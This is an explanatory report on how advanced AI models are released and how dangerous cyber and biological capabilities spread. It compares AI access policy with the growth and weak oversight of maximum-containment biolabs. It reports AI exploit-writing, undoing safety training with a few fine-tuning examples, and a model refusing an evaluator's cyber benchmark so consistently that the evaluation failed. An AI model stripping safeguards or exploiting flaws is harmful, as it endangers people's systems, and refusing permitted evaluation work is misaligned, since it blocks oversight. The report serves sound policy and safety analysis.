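# Wider access to advanced AI and the spread of dangerous capabilities

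## Forms of access to AI and the meaning of dangerous capability

Companies and research groups that build advanced AI models have to decide who may use them and on what terms. Some publish a model for anyone to download. Others keep it on their own servers and let customers use it remotely, sometimes only after checking their identity. This decision matters more than it does for most software because some abilities that help doctors, scientists and network defenders would also help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon.

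Computer security offers a well-documented example. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Defenders quickly put the model to use. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped 271 additional fixes in its April release, more than twenty times its monthly average according to Anthropic's *Defense at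 the pace threats now demand*. By June, roughly fifty organisations with early access had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic's researchers also tested the model's ability to attack software by giving it Firefox flaws that were already public. It produced working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a machine) in hours instead of weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported. Speed matters because of the patch gap, the time between the release of a fix and the moment everyone has installed it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that a large share of real-world harm happens in that gap, and that the fix itself shows an attacker where the bug was. Each of Mozilla's fixes therefore protected the people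 who installed it, but also gave attackers a clue about how to target those who hadn't.

Building a model that can patch software vulnerabilities but not exploit them looks difficult. Anthropic did not set out to train Mythos Preview in these skills. They came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and the improvements that made the model better at patching also made it better at exploiting. In one test over roughly 7,000 entry points into software repositories, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 caused a single crash at the middle level of severity, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to a group of large firms and about 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. This creates a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a model before it, or an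 equivalent, becomes widely available.

### Weights, training and running a model

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine what it produces from a given input. The developer sets them through training, which involves feeding the model examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the weights to answer a question without changing them.

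Training a leading model costs far more than running one. Training takes hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Meta's large Llama 3.1 model in a compressed form would require at least eight high-end chips, at about $200,000. Some smaller models run on a personal computer. Users also don't have to buy the chips. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives prices at which one long attempt at a simulated network attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download, cost about $1.19.

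Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without paying to train it. Most arguments for and against releasing models rely on this fact.

### What makes a capability dangerous

A capability is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, adds a second sense that matters for AI in particular: a user may be able to modify a system that its developer designed only for good purposes until it serves bad ones. Plenty of dual-use abilities are fairly tame. A model that corrects grammar will also tidy up a fraudulent email. The dangerous ones are those whose misuse could do severe damage, and the two fields that cause most concern are cyberattacks and biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards to the models they launched in 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, because their tests could not rule out meaningful help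 to novices trying to develop such weapons. (Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans.)

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more people, groups or states. A capability can spread without any particular model leaking. When Anthropic warned in April that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon "proliferate", it was mainly worried that other developers would build equivalents and take less care with them.

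That possibility complicates any estimate of the harm a release does. If attackers already have a substitute, meaning another model or method that gives them an adequate version of the same capability, then withholding this one model protects nobody very much. Marginal risk is the name for what remains after allowing for substitutes:

marginal risk = expected harm with this form of access − expected harm if attackers have only their substitutes

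The second term is difficult because it depends on the attacker. A skilled exploit writer could replace Mythos Preview with a few weeks of work, so the model saves that person time. Someone who could never have written the exploit might gain the entire ability. The marginal risk of a single release can therefore be small if the attacker is skilled and large if the attacker is not.

Bengio and colleagues also point out that small increases in risk add up. If each of fifteen successive releases raises expected harm by 5 percent over the one before, expected harm roughly doubles (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08). A developer who compares each model only with the previous one would see no alarming increase and would miss the doubling.

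### Five forms of access

| Form of access | What the user can do | What the provider can see | Can the provider withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Download, run, retrain and pass on the model | Nothing, once someone runs a private copy | No |
| General hosted access | Send requests through an app or a programming interface; sometimes adapt the model on the provider's servers | The account, and requests and answers as far as the terms allow | Yes, for one user or for everyone |
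| Vetted access | The same, with fewer blocks on sensitive work | The same, plus a verified identity and a stated purpose | Yes |
| Output-only access | Receive a finished product, such as a software patch, without prompting the model | The material the user submits and the product that comes back | Yes, except for products already delivered |
| Access to compute | Train a model, or run any model the user has a copy of | Identity, billing and hardware use; usually not code or data | Yes for rented chips; rarely for chips the user owns |

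"Open weights" is a narrower term than "open source", though people use the two interchangeably. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but can't rebuild it. Many attach a licence that forbids certain uses. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that such licences are very effective, and cite allegations that Chinese military users had adapted Meta's models despite an explicit ban in the terms.

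Developers can offer a single model to different people in different forms. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes three forms in which the company was offering the successor to Mythos Preview by August 2026. The general public could use Claude Fable 5, a version that blocked dual-use security work. Selected organisations could use Claude Mythos 5 directly. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest repairs, but could not ask it for an exploit.

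Vetting can be fairly demanding. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals show government photo identification and organisations give their registration details. Anthropic keeps records of use for most participants and may narrow or withdraw access at any time. OpenAI runs a similar two-tier system, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

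The argument for output-only access is that most misuse requires steering the model, and someone who only receives a patch can't steer it towards an attack. Some risk remains, because a patch points to the bug it repairs, and a list of unrepaired flaws would be even more useful to someone who stole it. Even so, receiving one result at a time gives users far less capability than controlling a model that can produce more.

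Compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run models, differs from the other forms of access because the provider supplies no model. A user who rents chips can load published weights onto them and use those weights in any way the hardware allows. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) concludes that cloud companies can check who a customer is, measure how much computing the customer uses, and probably tell whether a job is training a large model. They can't currently confirm finer details, such as what data went into the training, without access to the customer's code and data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has tested them systematically against customers who disguise their work. If one provider turns a customer away, the customer can also split the job among several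 others.

### Why publication is irreversible

Model weights are files that can be copied perfectly. If a developer regrets publishing a model, hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take it down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it and post it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. According to AISI, releasing the weights permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor use, control who has access, withdraw the model, and strengthen safeguards as weaknesses appear. Users can often remove the model's built-in safeguards too.

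Under hosted access, the user never holds the model's weights. Shevlane compares the arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The owner can cancel the keycard, but this does nothing about exploits or instructions that a user has already obtained, and it works only while the weights stay secret. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, intending to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

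The idea of a range of options between secrecy and publication is fairly recent. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, studying possible misuse as it went, and people argued about whether this was prudent or silly. For GPT-3, it let approved users reach the model through an interface. Shevlane named this second approach structured access and gave a rationale for it. Earlier debate had been about which pieces of information about a model to share. Shevlane objected that no amount of "how to" knowledge is the right amount to share, because users who know too little can't use the technology at all, and those who know enough to use it well also know enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers had run into this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the final piece of code needed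 to produce text. Users couldn't do anything with the model unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of it.

Solaiman then described a gradient of access with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More openness makes outside research and auditing easier but control harder, while less openness concentrates power in the companies that hold the models, a concern Solaiman took as seriously as misuse. In response to this concern, Shevlane argued that developers need not make the access decisions themselves; governments could regulate those decisions, or another body could make them. Solaiman and colleagues later added that people may still be unable to use a published model if they lack the hardware or skill to run it, which is one reason to count compute as a separate form of access.

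### Biosafety levels

Biologists have used a graded system of this kind for decades. In the United States, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health, defines the levels. Biosafety level 1 covers work with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and requires little more than hand-washing and ordinary good practice. Level 2 adds precautions for moderately hazardous agents. Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Level 4, the maximum, is for lethal pathogens that usually lack a treatment or vaccine, such as Ebola virus. According to SafetySkills' *Biosafety Levels in the Laboratory*, staff at a Level 4 laboratory enter through an airlock and work in sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits,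 typically in a separate building or a fully isolated zone, and the laboratory filters its exhaust air and records everyone who enters or leaves. Lab Manager explains that the level is set by a risk assessment of the work rather than by the organism alone, so the same microbe may require different levels depending on the procedure, the volume and the concentration.

BSL-4 laboratories are a useful comparison for AI. Governments and universities built them for public benefit, to diagnose and study the worst infections and find treatments, but they hold material that could cause a catastrophe if it escaped or someone stole it. Their number has also grown faster than the arrangements for overseeing them. The comparison is imperfect because laboratories physically contain pathogens, which get out only by accident or crime. A developer can legally and deliberately release a model's weights in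 an afternoon, and cannot recall them afterward.

### Three positions

Most people who have thought about access to advanced AI hold one of three positions. Supporters of open release want developers to publish model weights so that anyone can use, study and adapt them. Supporters of legal limits want the law to determine who may obtain the most capable models. Supporters of vetted and staged access want vetted users to get powerful models first, and access to widen as safeguards and defences improve.

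Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about how much a widely available model adds to what attackers can already do, how long withholding a model delays misuse, and which attackers it delays. They also disagree about whether safeguards can survive once the weights are public, and what changes when more people can get the computing power to train and run their own models. The history of high-containment laboratories is relevant to two further disputes, over which parts of their oversight could work for AI and who should pay for it.

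## How maximum-containment laboratories multiplied faster than their oversight

Before 1990 the United States had two BSL-4 laboratories, one run by the Army at Fort Detrick in Maryland and one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. Three more opened over the next decade, and after the attacks of September 2001 American institutions built, began or planned another ten. These numbers come from a 2007 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Manuel (2008) explains in *Oversight Without Obstruction* that growth was even greater at the next level down, BSL-3. GAO counted 1,356 BSL-3 laboratories registered with the government because they handled certain regulated pathogens, but nobody knew how many others there were.

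Other countries were building too. Global BioLabs, a project of King's College London and George Mason University, counted 59 BSL-4 laboratories in 23 countries in 2021 and 69 in 27 countries by early 2023. The Japan Times (2023) compared the 69 with about 25 a decade earlier, which probably overstates the growth. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) lists 51 of the 69 as operating, 3 as under construction and 15 as planned. If the older figure counted only working laboratories, the number roughly doubled in ten years rather than nearly tripling.

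Doubling is still fast for buildings like these. The planners of one large American facility allowed four years for construction alone. Gregory Koblentz, who co-directs Global BioLabs, told a congressional subcommittee that three-quarters of all BSL-4 laboratories had started work since 2000 (*Biosafety and Risky Research*, 2023). Europe has the most, with 24 operating and 2 on the way. Asia has more planned (11) than operating (9).

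### Why countries built them

The first wave of construction followed the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in autumn 2001 and the spread of SARS through Asia in 2003. American officials worried about farms as well as people, because foot-and-mouth disease had just forced Britain to slaughter more than six million animals. In 2004 President Bush ordered new laboratories for exotic animal diseases. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which was paying for 13 regional BSL-3 laboratories, said the country had "a serious shortage" of high-containment space.

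Covid-19 set off another wave. By early 2023 nine countries had announced 12 new BSL-4 laboratories since the start of the pandemic, and five of the nine had never had one. India alone planned four, on top of the two it already had.

Some governments mainly want to diagnose outbreaks themselves. The Science for Africa Foundation argues that Africa needs more BSL-3 laboratories because outbreaks are very hard to contain in places that have none. Sierra Leone got its first fixed BSL-3 laboratory in 2015, with Chinese help, during the Ebola emergency. Peters (2021) adds longer-running pressures in rich and poor countries alike, as populations grow and mix more and people move into areas where they meet unfamiliar pathogens. National prestige probably plays some part too, but it's hard to document because a ministry requesting laboratory funding will cite outbreaks whatever its other motives.

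Manuel credits high-containment laboratories with the diagnostic test for Ebola, antitoxins for botulism and treatments for drug-resistant tuberculosis. Most BSL-4 laboratories do this kind of work. Of the 66 whose ownership Global BioLabs could establish, 41 are government public-health institutions, 13 are mainly for defence, 10 belong to universities and 2 are private. About half of the laboratories are smaller than 200 square metres, roughly the size of a singles tennis court.

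Maximum-containment laboratories tend to be in cities. Of the 62 with a known location, 46 have more than 50,000 people living within two and a half miles. A public-health laboratory is more useful near the hospitals that send it samples, but an accidental release in a city would reach more people.

### Scoring the rules

Global BioLabs graded all 27 countries that have or plan a BSL-4 laboratory on how well their national rules cover these laboratories. Its researchers built the scorecard from requirements shared by six international frameworks and added a few of their own, such as legal protection for whistleblowers. The scorecard has 41 items worth 48 points. Eighteen items (20 points) cover biosafety, including mandatory safety training and incident reporting. Another 18 (18 points) cover biosecurity, including staff vetting and export controls. The last five (10 points) cover oversight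 of dual-use research. Points go mainly to publicly available laws and regulations, and guidance documents earn none.

Of the 27 countries, 21 scored high on biosafety and 12 on biosecurity. Only Canada scored high on dual-use research, and it was the only country with a comprehensive national law on the subject. Nine countries scored zero on dual-use research.

The table shows some of King's College London's scores. The researchers used published indexes of corruption, political freedom, conflict and similar things to calculate the last two columns, which give each country's percentile rank within the group of 27. A country ranked 60 does better than about 60 percent of the group.

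| Country | Biosafety (of 20) | Biosecurity (of 18) | Dual-use research (of 10) | Total (of 48) | Governance rank | Stability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 20 | 17 | 9 | 46 | 86 | 66 |
| United States | 19 | 18 | 5 | 42 | 60 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 17 | 5 | 40 | 76 | 63 |
| France | 19 | 18 | 1 | 38 | 63 | 52 |
| China | 18 | 15 | 0 | 33 | 25 | 26 |
| Germany | 19 | 9 | 4 | 32 | 81 | 72 |
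| Kazakhstan | 16 | 13 | 1 | 30 | 22 | 42 |
| India | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 30 | 15 |
| Philippines | 7 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 22 | 10 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 29 | 25 |

The dual-use scores depend a good deal on the weight given to having a national law, which is worth four of the ten points. The United States leaves the review of risky projects to the agencies that fund them, and it scored 5, the most a country with that approach can get. Someone who thinks review by funders works about as well as a law would see a smaller gap between the United States and Canada.

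I'd side with the scorecard here, because review by funders misses work that they don't fund.

*Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* (Morse, 2025) reports that governments now pay for less than half of life-science research. A pharmaceutical company, for example, funded the team that built an infectious horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA.

All these scores measure written rules. A country can score well and enforce nothing, and a careful laboratory can do much more than its national law requires. The governance and stability ranks are a rough attempt to allow for this. Countries in the lower half for governance have 12 of the 51 working laboratories (24 percent) and 10 of the 18 planned or under construction (56 percent). The scorecards show that much of the new building is in countries with few rules and a weaker record of carrying them out, but they come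 from a single moment, so they can't show oversight falling behind year by year. Koblentz points out that these countries still have time to pass laws before the laboratories open.

Joining international bodies is evidently easier than passing laws. Global BioLabs scored each country out of 14 for taking part in treaties and expert groups, giving India 10 and Saudi Arabia 9.

### Why nobody was responsible for the total

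In the United States, the expansion resulted from many separate decisions, as the Army, the CDC, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health each worked out how much laboratory space its own mission required. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) called for a national strategy. CIDRAP's *GAO report reiterates biolab oversight gaps* recounts that GAO also advised the National Security Advisor to name one agency to determine how many laboratories the country needed and what risks they brought. GAO repeated the finding after another review in 2013, and in 2014 its auditors told Congress that no single agency was responsible for determining the combined risk of continued expansion.

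The total number of laboratories matters because their risks add up. Experts told GAO that every high-containment laboratory carries some baseline risk from human error. If, for illustration, each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious release in any year, an agency adding one laboratory would call that acceptable. With 51 laboratories, the chance of at least one release would be about 5 percent a year (1 − 0.999^51). Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem with successive AI models.

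In Britain, by contrast, new high-containment laboratories need approval or a licence from a central body, according to The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight*, so at least one office knows they exist.

Internationally, there are even more funders and no central body. A US National Academies list of laboratories includes a tuberculosis laboratory in Djibouti funded by France's development agency and a naval research unit in Egypt funded by the US Department of Defense. A donor can pay for a laboratory even if no one has passed laws to govern it. Of 34 African countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory, 32 lack biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training requirements, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026).

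Several international groups work on laboratory safety, but King's College London found that the ones most focused on it have the least power. One group of national regulators has 11 member countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) has 194, but it gives biorisk management a low priority. WHO does inspect the American and Russian laboratories that hold the last stocks of smallpox virus every two years. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to declare their BSL-4 laboratories annually. Between 2017 and 2021, however, only 78 to 92 of its 185 members sent in declarations each year, and most kept them private.

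### Voluntary standards and an undefined category

Good standards exist. WHO has published a laboratory biosafety manual since 1983, and in 2022 it added a framework for the responsible use of the life sciences that covers biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use research. The most detailed standard for managing these risks is ISO 35001, which the International Organization for Standardization issued in 2019. It requires laboratories that adopt it to assess their risks, keep a register of incidents, train staff continually, review all their procedures before bringing in a new pathogen, and document everything so that an outsider can audit it. It doesn't prescribe particular equipment.

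Laboratories can ignore international biorisk standards if national law lets them. Garbuglia and colleagues found that use of ISO 35001 was still limited in 2026. Some European countries had no accredited body able to carry out a certification audit, and governments generally don't ask for a certificate before authorising a laboratory. As a result, national practice varies widely. Canada and the Philippines make laboratories renew their licences every year, while England and Germany issue permanent ones. Countries also disagree on the containment needed to diagnose Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever. France and Sweden recommend BSL-4, the United States allows BSL-3, and Bulgaria and Turkey recommend BSL-2.

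Global BioLabs worries most about laboratories that call themselves "BSL-3 plus" or "BSL-3 enhanced", a category that no international guideline defines. These are ordinary BSL-3 laboratories with added precautions for riskier work. One might filter its exhaust air and make staff shower on the way out, while another might add only extra training. Global BioLabs found 57 of them. Scientists have used such laboratories to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus and to make potential pandemic pathogens more virulent or transmissible, but there is little or no research on whether the added precautions are enough. The Biological Weapons Convention's declarations don't cover these laboratories. A scientist who wants to do risky work without the burdens of BSL-4 can therefore use one of them, and outsiders can tell very little from the label about how safe it is.

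### What accidents revealed

In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after exposure to a microbe that the worker was neither trained nor authorised to handle. Doctors confirmed the illness 62 days after the exposure. Manuel reports that the university did not tell the CDC, although the law required it to. Federal rules already covered the laboratory, but the reporting rule relied on the institution to report itself.

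In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease appeared on farms near Pirbright in southern England, where several laboratories worked with the virus. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated in the wild, but vaccine makers still used it, so investigators quickly suspected the site. They thought that contaminated wastewater had probably leaked from a damaged pipe into the soil, and that vehicles had carried the mud away. Britain had the central approval system that GAO admired, so the government knew where the laboratories were, but approval had not ensured that the drains were maintained.

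In 2014, staff found boxes of old vials in an unsecured storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington. The vials dated from 1946 to 1964, and some held smallpox virus. Inspectors can check only the stocks that laboratory staff know about, and Global BioLabs found that only 17 of the 27 countries it covers require laboratories to keep an inventory for biosafety purposes. Also in 2014, the CDC accidentally mixed a dangerous bird flu strain into a harmless one and sent it to another laboratory, whose staff noticed the mistake.

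A wider survey cited by Garbuglia and colleagues found 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021. Staff errors in following procedures accounted for 69 percent of them. Three-quarters of the escapes involved pathogens from the second-highest risk group, which BSL-3 laboratories usually handle, so the attention on BSL-4 laboratories may be somewhat misplaced. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because many countries don't require reporting. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* argues that this weakens safety overall, since a laboratory can't assess its risks properly without evidence from accidents and near misses elsewhere.

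People still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. The case for better oversight doesn't depend on the answer, and Global BioLabs made that case regardless of the pandemic's origins.

### Why the counts disagree

A 2025 study by Atalay Muluneh and colleagues counted 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries, and 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States. Garbuglia and colleagues compared the BSL-4 count with Global BioLabs' 69 and a WHO figure of 43. New construction can't explain the gap between 69 and 110, because the 69 already included the planned laboratories Global BioLabs knew of.

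Counts of maximum-containment laboratories differ partly because countries define "maximum containment" differently. Global BioLabs used the criteria in WHO's manual. A researcher who accepts a laboratory's own description, or counts two suites on one campus separately, will get a higher number.

Counts also depend on whether they include unfinished laboratories. For the United States in 2008, the Federation of American Scientists listed 12 BSL-4 laboratories, while GAO counted five. Three of the 12 were under construction and two were unconfirmed. Excluding those five leaves seven, so most of the apparent disagreement was about laboratories that weren't yet running or might not have been.

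BSL-3 laboratories are harder to count because there are so many and no complete list exists. *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched scientific papers for them and found them in 57 countries. This method may miss laboratories that don't publish, such as hospital laboratories that only run diagnostic tests. American laboratories are easy to find this way, partly because, as *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness* points out, federal grants require researchers to publish their findings and describe their methods.

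Muluneh's total may well be the best available for BSL-3 laboratories, but the difference between it and an older count should not be taken as growth. The sources agree closely on dual-use research of concern. Muluneh's team found that 92 percent of countries with a BSL-3 laboratory had no guidelines on it, and Global BioLabs gave 24 of its 27 countries a low score on the subject.

### Developments since 2023

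Global BioLabs had asked the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states set its policy, for a resolution endorsing ISO 35001 and calling for guidance on BSL-3 plus laboratories. In 2024 the Assembly adopted WHA77.7, a non-binding resolution on laboratory biological risk management that urges governments to strengthen their own rules. Two years later Garbuglia and colleagues still found no binding international oversight and no agreed certification scheme for BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratories. They propose an independent body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the expertise to evaluate laboratories' buildings, work and maintenance budgets.

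American policy changed more abruptly. A new federal policy on risky pathogen research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. In the meantime, the order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly, experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible with serious consequences for society. It ended funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries whose oversight the government considers inadequate. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

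The National Institutes of Health then asked grant-holders to report any of their projects that the pause might cover, which again relies on institutions to report themselves. The 120 days ended in September 2025 without a replacement policy. The order also called for a strategy on research that receives no federal money, which American rules have mostly not covered.

Conditions on grants can't control a laboratory that the government doesn't know exists. *From Reedley to Las Vegas* (Honeyman, Moa and colleagues) describes two such laboratories, neither of them anything like a BSL-4 facility. In Reedley, California, investigators searched a warehouse where a company was operating without a licence, and found sick and dead mice, vials labelled as HIV and the Covid-19 virus, and a freezer labelled "Ebola". The authorities destroyed the samples without testing them, so nobody knows whether the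 labels were accurate. In early 2026 police and the FBI searched a house in Las Vegas that property records linked to the same company, and found refrigerated vials and laboratory equipment in a locked garage. The authorities had learned about the garage from a cleaner who fell ill five days after going inside.

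## The case for releasing model weights openly

Some governments build high-containment laboratories so that they can diagnose outbreaks without relying on another country. Many supporters of open weights want something similar for AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who holds a model's weights can run it privately, adapt it, study it and keep it, whatever its developer later decides. A customer of a hosted service can do these things only as far as the provider allows.
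2. Many of the people who would benefit, including network defenders and the governments of poorer countries, can't train a leading model and can't count on hosted access to one.
3. Capable open models already exist, and most of them are Chinese. A country that forbids its own developers to publish weights leaves those models in circulation and loses influence over how safe they are.
4. Governments should therefore make open models safer instead of banning them.

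Supporters of open release mostly accept that it carries risks. In the industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, they concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use, and that closed models can also fail or be breached.

Supporters of open weights have different motives. Some have a commercial interest. Hugging Face runs a large site for sharing open models, and Microsoft can sell computing time to customers who run them. Others worry about countries with little hardware, or want American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Opponents have commercial interests too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an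 adviser to President Trump, warns of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Because companies on both sides would profit from winning, their motives are a poor guide to who is right.

### What people gain by holding the weights

Hosted access to a model can end quickly, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic told to cut off non-U.S. access, and open-source surged 30%*, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to stop offering Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to anyone outside the United States. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the country, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company suspended both models for everyone. The department later reversed its ban on Fable 5, but writers in Lawfare, a national-security publication, think the lost trust will be hard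 to repair. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open weights to "control their fate".

The order could not affect anyone running a downloaded model. Published weights cannot be recalled, which makes releasing them dangerous but is also a large part of their appeal to these users.

Open weights can also protect privacy. *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), an opinion article about India, points out that when a ministry or bank builds on Claude or ChatGPT, a company under US jurisdiction processes every query. Running an open model on Indian hardware avoids this. The article concludes that an open Chinese model might give India more sovereignty than the American services, despite the tensions between India and China.

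Researchers also want models that they can test without asking permission. In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, says that some providers give special access to people studying defence, but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates models, could not finish a cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the tasks, which made it easy to evaluate but would make it just as easy to misuse.

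Some of this research can be done without the weights. In 2024 Qi and colleagues used as few as ten examples to undo the safety training of Llama 2, whose weights were public, and of the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. They adapted GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20. Weights matter most for experiments that read or change a model's internal numbers directly. Without the weights, outsiders need the developer's help to run these experiments.

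### Countries that cannot train their own models

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the case for open weights on behalf of poorer countries. Gomes notes that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips needed for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI clusters, and China has about 15 percent. A country without such hardware can't train a leading model, but it can download a smaller one and adapt it on ordinary servers.

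The cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes argues that cheaper hosted models still won't solve the problem, because a country that uses models hosted abroad has to send its data there and can't adapt the models to its own language and institutions as it sees fit.

Gomes argues that restricting access may make people less safe. If a government blocks open models without offering a supervised alternative, he expects users to turn to unofficial channels, offshore providers and smuggled hardware, where nobody can audit them. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

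This evidence shows only that some people evade restrictions, but those restrictions can still reduce total misuse. Neither example involves a restriction on model weights.

Developers already cannot see what people do with open weights on their own machines. A ban on open weights would therefore reduce visibility only if it drove people away from monitored services, such as cloud companies that host open models.

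Gomes doesn't defend unrestricted release. He wants new AI chips to include tamper-resistant components that enforce three rules:

- The chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size.
- They would report to a licensing authority at regular intervals, and lose some capability if they failed to.
- Models at roughly the current frontier would run only as approved copies on verified hardware.

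The last rule is hard to reconcile with open weights as most people understand them, because people can't freely copy and use a model that runs only where an authority has approved it. In practice, Gomes seems to be defending open release for smaller models and something closer to licensed copies for the most capable ones. He acknowledges that older chips would also stay outside the system for years.

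Gomes wants access and oversight to arrive together, which often didn't happen with high-containment laboratories. He proposes that regional authorities, under bodies such as the African Union, check that AI hardware complies, so that richer countries don't do all the checking. Development banks could help pay for the first projects, such as those in health services and schools.

### What a ban in one country would achieve

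Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious users from getting comparable models elsewhere. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that a ban on American open models would lead less safe Chinese ones to spread even further. Chinese open models are often cheaper than American closed ones, and companies like being able to modify them and keep their data in-house.

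Hedlin thinks American developers could make the whole supply of open models safer. The United States has many safety researchers and an estimated 75 percent of the world's computing capacity, which it could use to remove dangerous capabilities from models before release and build safeguards that users can't easily strip out. It could then share these methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also argues that if only China publishes frontier models, an American proposal for a joint safety standard would look like an attempt to cripple a competitor, whereas if both countries publish them, both would give something up under the standard.

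To get there, he suggests three ways of supporting American open models:

- The government would promise to pay for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety, with tens of billions of dollars available and nothing due until delivery.
- Federal agencies that need customised models would favour American open ones when they buy.
- Companies with closed models would sell distillation rights, which would let open developers train on the closed models' answers.

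The argument that a ban is futile works only for models no better than those already in circulation. The UK's AI Security Institute puts leading open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. An American company that published a model five or six months behind the best closed ones would add little to what attackers can do, but publishing a frontier model would give them capabilities they couldn't otherwise download. Hedlin wants frontier open models, so his proposal depends heavily on safety methods that researchers haven't yet developed. Paying only for models that pass a safety standard would help, provided the standard is strict enough and developers don't publish the models that fail anyway.

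### The safe-harbour proposal

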